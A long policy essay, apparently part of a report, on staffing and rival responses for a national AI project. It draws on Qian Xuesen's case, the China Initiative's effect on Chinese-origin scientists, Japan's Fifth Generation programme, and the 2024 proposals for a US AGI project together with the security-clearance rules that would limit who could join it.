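In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026), Cole Donovan, who once handled research security in the White House science office, traces America's present strategic position to Qian's expulsion. That probably gives Qian too much credit. From 1957 the Soviet Union supplied China with missiles, drawings and advisers, and the first ballistic missile China built, flown in November 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. Moscow had withdrawn its advisers that summer, so Chinese engineers had to develop the next missile themselves. It failed its first test in 1962 and flew successfully in 1964. Qian may have mattered most in those years, more for knowing how to organise a research institute and train engineers who had never worked on a rocket than for any single design.

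Qian Xuesen did not build China's atomic bomb, which makes it a useful comparison. Qian Sanqiang, a physicist who had worked in France, was a leading figure in that programme, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. Li Hengde, who had studied in Pennsylvania, founded the country's first programme in nuclear materials. Qian Ji, who helped build China's first satellite, had studied at a Chinese university. With people like these and the Soviet designs, China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian Xuesen. He may have saved the country several years, but nobody has a good way to measure that.

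It is also unclear whether Qian would have stayed in America. By some accounts he applied for US citizenship in 1949, but his wife said much later that he never did. Other Chinese scientists were going home by choice then. Still, he had a permanent post and two young children born in the United States. He announced his resignation only after the army took his clearance, which suggests that the army's decision drove him to leave.

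Vannevar Bush's wartime argument for keeping scientists under suspicion inside a project fits Qian well, because he already knew much of what the army wanted to protect, but it fits a new applicant less well. Turning down an applicant loses some talent but gives away no secrets, whereas dismissing an experienced researcher may lose both. If a government took over an existing AI lab and then demanded clearances, the people it dismissed would already know the lab's methods. Qian's case is therefore more relevant to a takeover than to a new laboratory.

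Donovan sees a milder version of the problem in current grant rules. Federal agencies are expected to turn down applicants with ties to adversary governments, but the applicants keep their ideas and can look for money elsewhere. Scientists can also leave without being under suspicion. Donovan's other example is Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer who went home because the United States offered too little support for long-term mathematical research. Arıkan invented a coding method that became part of 5G, and the Chinese company Huawei used it heavily.

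### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in the autumn of 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. He said the threat now extended beyond defence and intelligence targets to "universities and research institutions" (quoted in Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). MIT Technology Review later counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants over three years, according to the South China Morning Post's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*.

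Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. They usually accused the scientists of failing to tell a US funding agency about a position or grant in China, and seldom of spying. The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. After agents arrested him in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

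Scientists and civil rights groups accused the department of ethnic profiling. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that the investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early. The department ended the programme on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who made the decision, said that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped create a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He maintained that the prosecutors had acted on real security concerns. The investigations continued under a broader strategy against hostile states.

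A country can lose scientists to this kind of suspicion in three ways. Some leave, some never come, and some stay but avoid sensitive work. These losses differ in size and would affect a national AI project differently, but public debate tends to treat them as one.

### People who leave

The sociologist Yu Xie led the main attempt to measure departures. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tracked scientists with common Chinese surnames whose first paper listed a US address, and counted them as leaving for China once their papers listed Chinese addresses and no US ones. This method misses people who do not publish, including many in industry, and cannot distinguish immigrants from American-born scientists with Chinese surnames.

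The final version, *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its count of departures to all countries rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and Chemistry World puts the total over that period at nearly 20,000. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, departures were 75 percent higher after the Initiative began, and two-thirds of the scientists who left went to China.

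The Initiative probably added to these departures, but many would have happened without it, and it is hard to say how many it caused. Moves to China had been rising for years as Chinese universities offered more money and better posts. The 2022 draft's yearly counts for China alone add up to 370 scientists in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The total grew by about 14 percent a year before the Initiative and 12 percent a year during it. It rose by more people each year after 2018, but the rate of growth did not rise. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because closed borders stopped some moves while hostility towards Asian Americans encouraged others.

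Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues also ran an online survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest. The 1,304 respondents were scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Xie's team asked them whether they felt welcome and safe, feared doing research or working with colleagues in China, or had considered leaving. Of those who replied, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Junior faculty and people with federal grants were especially likely to have considered it.

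Scientists who think about leaving may not leave, and Xie and colleagues say that very few had returned to China compared with the number who stayed. They could not draw a random sample, and they warn that people with grievances may have been more eager to respond, which would exaggerate the harm. Respondents who explained why they felt unsafe named anti-Asian hate and violence (65 percent) almost as often as government investigations (67 percent). The survey also covered university faculty, not the company engineers an AI project would most want to hire.

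There is better evidence for AI. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked researchers from a random sample of papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2019, 100 of these researchers had a first degree from China and were working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who went to China could easily be anywhere from 5 to 17 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified employers by their headquarters, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office could count as having stayed. But the result is close to the long-run pattern, in which around 90 percent of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate remained. There was no mass departure from this group,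 even though the period covered the whole pandemic and most of the Initiative.

In October 2026, The New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times reprinted the article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), the version from the news agency IANS, describes that one person as a researcher who moved from the United States to China. Readers could easily conclude that almost nobody goes back to China.

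The 30-to-1 ratio comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026 after analysing more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. The ratio compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with people with American first degrees who work in China. Both numbers describe where people were in 2025, not who moved that year. They leave out people who graduated in Beijing, took a doctorate in California and then went home, which is the group that critics of exclusion worry about.

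The ratio is still some evidence against a mass departure, because it could not be so high if Chinese researchers had left the United States in large numbers. Ma and Yang also found that the share of AI researchers in the United States with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022 and had fallen by 2025, but so few American graduates work in China that a small rise in their number could account for much of the fall. This evidence may not yet show the effects of recent visa restrictions and research cuts, because many of the researchers chose where to study or work years ago, as IANS reports. The 2025 data also predate the US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

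More researchers may now be returning to China, as Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees*. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them return (*Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*). One student's impression is weak evidence, but early-career researchers could well be more mobile than a group who already had American posts or university places in 2019.

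A few of those who returned have mattered a great deal. One of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten is Yang Zhilin, who founded the Beijing company Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, ranked alongside the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Yang wasn't pushed out of the US. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Apple wanted to hire him when he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and that his supervisor recalled he would have regretted never trying to start a company. Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to run an AI institute at Peking University, fits the critics' account better. An article thanking Donald Trump and the Initiative for sending home scientists like Zhu circulated widely on Chinese social media, though that isn't evidence of why Zhu left.

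Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, traced the researchers behind DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI company. The 80 who had ever held a US affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now live in China. Because the study started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, it was bound to find many who had chosen China. It therefore cannot show how often Chinese researchers leave the United States, but it does show that a Chinese lab gained some very good researchers who had spent time there.

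### People who never come

Many more Chinese researchers probably never come to the United States. In the NeurIPS sample from 2019, 37 percent of researchers with a Chinese first degree were at Chinese institutions. Ma and Yang put the share working in China at 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. The samples differed in size, so the exact rise is uncertain, but the direction is clear. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, around three-fifths now stay in China for their later studies too, so many never enter an American laboratory where a company might recruit them.

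This can happen even as the number of Chinese researchers in the United States keeps rising, because China is producing so many more of them. People with Chinese first degrees made up 57 percent of Ma and Yang's 2025 sample, 11 percentage points more than in 2022. Based on their percentages, about 19 in 20 of the elite researchers working in China took their first degree there. China has not managed to attract many foreign researchers, but it has not needed them. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that by the spring of 2026 China had nearly closed the gap with the United States in model performance.

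It is uncertain how much of this results from American suspicion. Ma and Yang give two likely reasons, the growing supply of AI jobs in China and tighter US visa rules for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. The Washington Times (2022) reported that new applications from China to American graduate programmes fell by 16 percent between the autumns of 2020 and 2021, while applications from India rose by 36 percent. The pandemic affected both countries, so it cannot easily explain the whole difference. Even so, a student who stays in Beijing for a good job may not have been influenced by the Justice Department at all. A secret American project would make this worse mainly if it cut back the open research that draws students to the United States. Clearance rules at a single site would not do that by themselves.

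### People who stay but avoid sensitive work

Migration figures don't count scientists who stay in America but turn down government work. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 45 percent of respondents who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to say so. Asked why, 84 percent of those 445 people said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66 percent worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would bring suspicion on them.

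Some behaviour seems to match these answers. Applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 17 percent overall between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 percent among Asian American scientists, though most of that period came before the Initiative. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, ran its own six-year investigation into undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences after the investigations, and that their publications had less impact. In interviews, 12 scientists at five institutions said they were reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Two had gone without NIH funding for several years. Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult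 climate" for Asian colleagues, as quoted in *Pandora's Box*.

For a national AI project, this effect may matter more than emigration. Clearance applicants must report foreign relatives, contacts and travel in far more detail than grant applicants, and a false answer can be a crime. An eligible Chinese-born American citizen might reasonably stay at a private company rather than apply. The United States would keep that person, and the government would never learn that it had lost an applicant. But 89 percent of Xie and colleagues' respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so many might apply if they trusted the process.

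### The case for caution

Security officials can point to real thefts by insiders. Hongjin Tan, a Chinese national with permanent US residence, worked on batteries for an American oil company and pleaded guilty in 2019 to stealing research on a product that the Justice Department valued at more than $1 billion. In 2021 a jury convicted Xiaorong You, a Chinese-born US citizen, of stealing formulas for drink-can coatings from Coca-Cola and another employer for a venture in China. The FBI said in January 2022 that it had about 2,000 open investigations into Chinese government theft of information and technology. It did not say how many belonged to the Initiative, and an investigation is not proof of theft. Still, a poor record in court does not prove that theft was rare, because spies can escape trial, as the atomic spy Theodore Hall did.

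Officials can also argue that the number of researchers lost is a misleading measure. One insider who copied a frontier system's model weights could help a rival more than a hundred researchers who moved abroad. If excluding people with foreign ties prevented even one such theft, that could justify losing many researchers. This is a strong argument, but it depends on excluding the right person, and a citizenship rule would have excluded Tan but admitted You.

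The same reasoning also makes departures more worrying than the averages suggest, since one founder like Yang may be worth more to China than dozens of ordinary recruits. No official can reliably tell in advance which applicant will steal or which rejected researcher will build a rival's best model. Donovan would therefore worry less about university researchers' affiliations and more about the technology itself, with proper classification for the few projects that need it and better protection for private companies, where most sensitive technology now originates. Tan and You both stole from companies, so the university grant checks that took up so much of the government's attention would not have covered either of them.

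## Japan's Fifth Generation project: how rivals answered a national AI programme

A national AI programme can prompt rivals to start their own. The clearest example in AI began in October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented foreign specialists in Tokyo with a ten-year plan for what it called fifth-generation computers. (The first four generations used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips.) By early 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had all approved large computing programmes, and supporters of each had pointed to Japan. The Japanese project fell well short of its promises, and it cost less than the largest of the programmes it helped to prompt.

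### What Japan planned to build

Japan's trade and industry ministry, MITI, wanted machines that could translate between languages, understand speech and draw conclusions from stored knowledge. It also wanted Japan to take the lead. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, described the project in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) as an attempt to break Japan's habit of copying other countries' science.

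The planners bet on logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given a list of parents and their children, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can name anyone's grandparents by searching for chains of facts that satisfy the rule. The programmer doesn't have to write a procedure for finding them. Hard problems have a great many chains to try, so the Japanese planned parallel machines, in which hundreds of processors would work on different parts of the search at once. They chose the logic language Prolog, whereas American AI researchers mostly used Lisp, according to a San José State University page.

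In 1982 MITI and Japan's computer manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that ICOT had around 100 young engineers and that the investment was ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The dollar figure uses an exchange rate from the end of the project. At the 1982 rate, it would have been nearer $220 million.

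### The American companies

The first big American response came from industry. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was alarmed by the Japanese plan and wrote to the presidents of American computer companies about it. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), this was partly why William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando early in 1982. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a private consortium whose members would collaborate on research they had previously done in competition.

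MCC opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies, which put about $300 million into it over the next eight years. The federal government helped mainly by passing a 1984 act that protected research consortia from antitrust suits, and by 1991 more than 173 consortia had registered. Many of MCC's founders did not want government money because of the red tape.

The Japanese plan was a real cause in this case, because specific people link its announcement to the meeting. But Norris and the others had been losing ground to Japanese chipmakers for years, and might well have formed a consortium anyway.

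### DARPA's billion dollars

The government's own answer was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, thought that chip design, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers badly short of money. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plan. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

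They also trace how the justification changed from one draft to the next. In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan, which he thought was aiming to lead the world in computing by the 1990s. By the draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main threat. The executive summary of the final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), does not mention Japan. It describes a driverless vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a carrier group in battle, and puts the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The three fields that Kahn wanted to fund stayed much the same throughout, which suggests that fear of Japan did not produce the programme.

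Cooper later admitted that he and Kahn had visited Japan, concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and heading down the wrong path, and used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. Hindsight may have influenced his account, because the project's disappointing results were common knowledge by the time of these interviews, and people don't like to admit that it had frightened them. But Kahn's drafts support what Cooper said.

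Congress, however, believed in the threat. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan was about to take the lead in a technology invented in America. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and named DARPA, which had funded his research for years, as a body that could respond. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to Japan. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista told him to spend substantially more. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December, and DARPA eventually spent just over $1 billion, on top of its existing computing budget.

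Japan's plan probably helped DARPA get the money, but it did not give DARPA the idea. An argument can lead to spending if the people who vote on the budget believe it, even if the official making it does not. It is harder to say how much money Japan's plan added, because Reagan was raising military spending fast and DARPA might have won a large sum by talking only about the Soviet Union. Roland and Shiman decline to guess whether the programme would have happened without Japan.

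### Britain and the European Community

Japan invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project. A British delegation of academics, civil servants and business people attended the October 1981 conference and looked into the offer. ICL, Britain's main computer maker, was negotiating with the Japanese company Fujitsu to survive, and those talks suggested that the two countries could work together only in narrow areas. Britain built its own programme instead. John Alvey of British Telecom chaired the committee that recommended it in 1982, and the government approved it the following year on the basis that companies were to pay for part of it.

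This is the strongest case for the Japanese plan as a cause, because the British committee followed so soon after the visit. But the money also met existing needs. ICL was already in trouble before the visit, and British AI researchers had been short of funds since 1973, when a report by the mathematician James Lighthill persuaded the government that their field had achieved little. Britain also started a competing project despite being invited to join the Japanese one.

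The European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT) is a weaker example of a response to the Fifth Generation project. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun bringing together the heads of Europe's large electronics companies by about 1980, when their main worry was losing the European market to American and Japanese firms in general. *Project START*, an article in a computing journal, nevertheless lists ESPRIT with MCC and Alvey as a response to "Japan's challenge", and MITI's announcement probably made it easier to persuade governments to pay for it. They approved the first phase in February 1984.

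Sweden's Institute of Computer Science was also partly a response to ICOT. It was founded in 1985 on the initiative of the telephone equipment maker Ericsson and the state telephone company.

| Programme | Period | Approximate sum | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1993 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Mainly the Japanese government |
| MCC | 1983–2000 | $300 million in the first eight years | Member companies |
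| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | US Department of Defense |
| Alvey | 1984–1990 | £350 million | British government and companies |
| ESPRIT, first phase | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) | European Community and companies |

These sums are only roughly comparable, since some include what companies contributed and others do not.

### How the project ended

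ICOT built its parallel machines. The Information Processing Society of Japan lists five models, one with 512 processors, and describes the system as the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. But few people wanted this kind of computer. Ordinary processors improved so quickly during the 1980s that special hardware for logic programs lost most of its advantage, and Japanese manufacturers saw little reason to sell it. The machines also could not converse or reason as people had expected in 1981. The main research ended in March 1992. That June, Fuchi told The New York Times that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had missed its grand goals.

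The project left behind 382 patents, 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, and about 100 software packages that anyone could download free, according to Tokyo Weekender. The magazine also faults the way the project's institute, ICOT, found its staff. Graduates first joined one of the partner companies, which lent them to ICOT after about six months. This suited Japan's custom of lifetime employment but restricted the young engineers on whom the project depended.

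*Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, by Treleaven, takes a more favourable view. It argues that the most valuable part of the project was the plan, because to write it the Japanese brought together their leading experts, collected the best information from abroad, agreed on where computing was going and passed the result to industry. That may be right, but foreigners could read the plan too, which probably limited the advantage it gave Japan.

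The American programme, Strategic Computing, did not achieve machine intelligence either. It had bet on parallel hardware much as Japan had, and the software was disappointing in both countries. DARPA's managers helped to show that computers with very large numbers of processors could work and find buyers, but they never found a good general way to program them for AI. By the late 1980s they had largely given up on intelligent machines and were pursuing raw speed. DARPA let the programme lapse on 30 June 1993, three months after Japan finished winding up its own project.

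### Why rivals overestimated it

Japan's reputation explains much of its rivals' reaction. Its companies had overtaken the Americans in memory chips within a decade, and Battista reminded Cooper of what they had done to the American car industry. Many in Washington credited MITI with these successes and assumed it could repeat them. But the successes came from learning to make known products better and more cheaply, which was little evidence that Japan could build a machine that reasoned, since nobody yet knew how to do that.

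Better information was available, but it made surprisingly little difference. ICOT published its work and welcomed visitors. Cooper and Kahn visited and correctly judged that they had little to fear, but they were asking Congress for money and had no reason to say so. Other American computer scientists thought Feigenbaum's warning was a false alarm, but it would bring their field more funding if Congress believed it. This suggests that a national AI project may not be able to calm its rivals by being open about its progress, because the foreigners best placed to judge it are often the people who would gain from a response to it.

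MITI's rivals also responded very early, committing most of their first money between 1982 and 1984, when ICOT had hardly built anything. They were responding to what Japan said it would do. Stalin, by contrast, knew about the American bomb project for years but spent without limit only after Hiroshima, perhaps because he had a war to fight and little to spare. The governments of the 1980s could answer Japan cheaply and please their own industries by doing it. Once their programmes existed, they had staff, contractors and goals of their own, and they continued despite Japan's difficulties.

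A government planning an AI project should therefore expect rivals to respond to its announcement, and to keep responding even if the project does badly. Overpromising could be the worst choice, since rivals might respond in full even though the project produces no lead.

### How far the comparison goes

Japan was an American ally that depended on the United States for its defence, and its project was open and commercial. Its rivals had nothing worse to fear than losing markets, so they had no reason to sabotage ICOT or go to war over it. When the United States did punish Japan in 1987, it used tariffs, and the dispute was over memory chips. The lack of sabotage therefore does not show that a project threatening a rival's security would be safe, and predictions that China would sabotage an American project need other evidence.

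The case is better evidence about spending. If a friendly country's plan for better office computers could help prompt a billion dollars of American military spending, an American project that openly sought military dominance should have at least as strong an effect on China. However, the race in chips had started before MITI's announcement. The Pentagon began a large programme to improve military chips in 1979, and in 1982 about forty American companies set up a fund for university research on semiconductors. MITI's announcement gave people who were already worried about Japan a named project, with a date and a budget, to cite. China is already spending heavily on AI, so an American announcement might increase that spending by less than the alarm it caused would suggest.

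The American response was also more military and more guarded than Japan's project. Japan gave its software away. DARPA planned to leave most of the basic research unclassified, but expected that doing so much of the work in industry would limit leaks to foreign competitors. DARPA had to promise the armed services something they could use against their Cold War enemy, and fear of Japanese weapons played very little part. Still, MITI could not control what its plan would help to justify abroad, and people in Washington used its commercial project to argue for robot vehicles and battle computers.

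## The 2024 proposals for a US project and who could be cleared to join it

Two proposals from 2024 brought a government-run AI project into American policy debate, but neither explains how the government would clear the staff. Japan staffed its Fifth Generation project with young engineers on loan from Japanese companies, whereas a US AI project would have to recruit from labs where many of the best researchers come from abroad. Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, studied the problem in 2025, and its recommendations would require large changes to the clearance system.

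### What the proposals would build

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had fired him that spring, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the essay to alarm American leaders about AI as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alarmed them about the Soviet Union in 1946. He mainly forecasts the project, though he also calls it the only sane option.

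He expects the leading labs to agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their work in a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government, rather than be literally nationalised. The venture might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does now. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. They would go through extreme vetting, work under constant monitoring in a sealed facility for classified material, and give up some of their freedom to leave.

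Aschenbrenner does not estimate how many of today's researchers would pass that vetting or agree to it. His project also could not be wholly American, because he wants to bring in Britain, for Google DeepMind, along with Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic research. That agreement brought the British Mission to Los Alamos, so his precedent depended on admitting foreign nationals.

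In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended, first on its list, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The report defines AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

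The Commission's plan would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The recommendation contains nothing about staff or clearances. Because the work would go to contractors, most researchers would presumably stay with their current employers, but anyone working on a classified contract would still need a clearance.

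Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. The Harrises therefore propose a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy, in which officials supervise security and the chain of command while the labs build the AI. Private investors would keep funding the work in return for a share of the profits.

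The Harrises want much more intrusive checks on staff than the labs make now. Researchers would have to disclose their travel history and where their relatives live, accept monitoring of their communications, and hand over personal phones and laptops for review. The Harrises concede that these measures slow research and frustrate researchers, and they want private companies to develop tools that make high-security work less cumbersome. They also ask what the government should do with researchers who fail the vetting. They write that "executive authorities and other tools" could help, but they redact the details, so readers can't judge whether the plan would avoid another case like Qian Xuesen's.

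Their main worry is Chinese pressure on staff. Several former defence and intelligence officers told them that Chinese intelligence selects its targets by ethnicity more than by nationality, so some US citizens are targets too. One former official described Chinese students in a Berkeley dormitory panicking during a power cut because they could not make a compulsory check-in. The official is anonymous, and outsiders cannot verify the story. But if the general claim is right, citizenship is a poor test of who is vulnerable to this pressure. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be more exposed than a Canadian with no family in China, yet only the American can apply for a clearance.

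### How the government clears someone

People cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. A company needs its own approval before it can sponsor anyone, and officials examine whether foreigners own or control it. An AI lab that had never done classified work would need this approval before it could sponsor its first researcher.

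Permanent residents do not meet the citizenship rule, however long they have lived in the country. Applicants fill in a long form about relatives, foreign contacts, travel, money, drug use and past addresses. Investigators then check the answers. The Harrises' interviewees found this process slow and patchy. Investigators can miss a criminal record if the applicant has moved across the country, and they do not search foreign-language sources or the location data that phone apps collect for advertisers.

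Officials called adjudicators weigh the results against 13 guidelines and settle any doubt in favour of national security. Under the guideline on foreign influence, they ask whether a relative, friend or investment abroad could give a foreign government a way to pressure the applicant. The country matters a great deal, so a sister in Toronto may hardly count while one in Beijing leaves the applicant with a heavy burden of proof. The applicant can try to meet that burden by showing deep and long-standing ties to the United States. Under the guideline on foreign preference, adjudicators ask whether the applicant has put another country first, for example by taking a job with its government or hiding its passport. Rejected applicants can appeal, which takes more time.

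In early 2025 the government took about eight months to complete a typical Top Secret clearance case. Some applicants receive an interim clearance after the first checks and can start work sooner, but people with complicated foreign ties are the least likely to get one.

The Harrises want the government to expand the limited access authorization, the narrow exception for foreign nationals, so that a national project could hire from abroad. But the executive order that permits limited access sets two conditions that would block much of this hiring. A foreign national may see only information at a level the United States would release to that person's country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. A British researcher could meet both conditions, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly could not, and Chinese nationals are probably the largest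 group the project would want. A president could rewrite the order, but would then have to defend letting Chinese citizens into the country's most secret programme.

Allied researchers have another route into the project, because the US government can accept another government's assurance that it has cleared its own citizens. This would suit the coalition Aschenbrenner proposes, but Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, got to Los Alamos in roughly the same way.

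### How many researchers the rules would exclude

Researchers with foreign ties have widely different prospects under these rules. Foreign nationals, including green-card holders, cannot get a full clearance. Dual citizens can, because a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify anyone who is open about it. Few dual citizens will be Chinese or Indian, since neither country lets its people keep their citizenship after they become Americans. US citizens with relatives abroad can also get a clearance, but their chances depend heavily on where the relatives live. Counts of foreign-born researchers leave out US-born children of immigrants, many of whom have relatives abroad.

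AI companies do not publish the citizenship of their research staff, so outsiders can only guess at the numbers. The most direct evidence in *America's Superintelligence Project* comes from an unnamed senior researcher at a leading lab, who put the foreign-born share at "well over 50%" and said that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's impression and cannot be taken as representative of the industry. Just Security cites an estimate of roughly 70 percent for 2023, which is consistent with the researcher's remark but includes Americans who studied abroad.

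Studies of conference papers classify researchers by where they took their first degree. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, found that in 2022 people with Chinese first degrees made up 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions, slightly more than people with American first degrees. Ma and Yang found that the Chinese share has grown since then, but neither study can show how many of these people have become American citizens.

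If 50 to 70 percent of frontier researchers are foreign-born, and between a third and a half of those have become citizens, then foreign nationals make up roughly 25 to 47 percent of the workforce. The naturalisation rate is a guess, and it may be too high, because AI researchers tend to be young and people born in China or India can wait many years for the permanent residence they need before they can become citizens. There isn't enough evidence to give even a rough range for dual citizens or citizens with close relatives abroad.

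### An illustrative calculation

The losses at each stage multiply:

usable team = headcount × share eligible × share cleared × share willing

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 researchers, 60 percent are citizens. If 90 percent of the citizens could pass the vetting, and 70 percent of those would take the job, the project would get 378 people. If the government waived the citizenship rule and the other percentages stayed the same, it would get 630.

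| Illustrative assumptions | Calculation | Usable team |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 378 |
| Citizenship rule waived | 1,000 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 630 |
| Rule waived, but only half of the foreign nationals pass vetting | (600 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.5) × 0.7 | 518 |
| Citizens only, 90 percent willing | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 486 |
| Citizens only, 40 percent willing | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 216 |

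Nobody knows the true values, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter. The figure of 630 overstates the waiver's benefit because it assumes that foreign nationals would pass the vetting as often as citizens do. Willingness to join can matter as much as citizenship, since a project that most people refused to join would be tiny even if every applicant passed the vetting. The factors also affect each other. Some citizens might refuse to join because the government had excluded their closest colleagues, so the citizenship rule could lose the project more people than the calculation shows.

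An eight-month wait for clearance would further reduce the amount of classified work people could do. It would take up 22 percent of a three-year project, so 378 people would do only as much classified work as 294 who could start immediately. They might do unclassified work while they waited, if the project had any.

Still, Aschenbrenner asks for only a few hundred people in his core team, so 378 could be enough. The rules would limit a project's choice, though, and it might not get the people it most needed.

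### Why eligible people might refuse

Money is the obvious reason. In 2025 most federal civil servants could earn no more than about $195,000 a year, while Meta was reportedly offering a few AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. The Harrises' partnership would avoid the federal pay limit, since the companies could keep employing the researchers. But much of a researcher's pay comes in company shares, which could lose value if the company were not allowed to sell its best model.

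The project's location could also deter researchers. The Harrises' security advisers recommended new buildings far from any city, because spies can hide listening equipment more easily in a crowded area. According to AI Frontiers, some secure facilities are underground and ban even fitness trackers. Researchers used to San Francisco might not want to move to a remote site, and their partners would need jobs there. Isolation would also slow down the people who did come, because AI researchers rely heavily on open-source software from outside.

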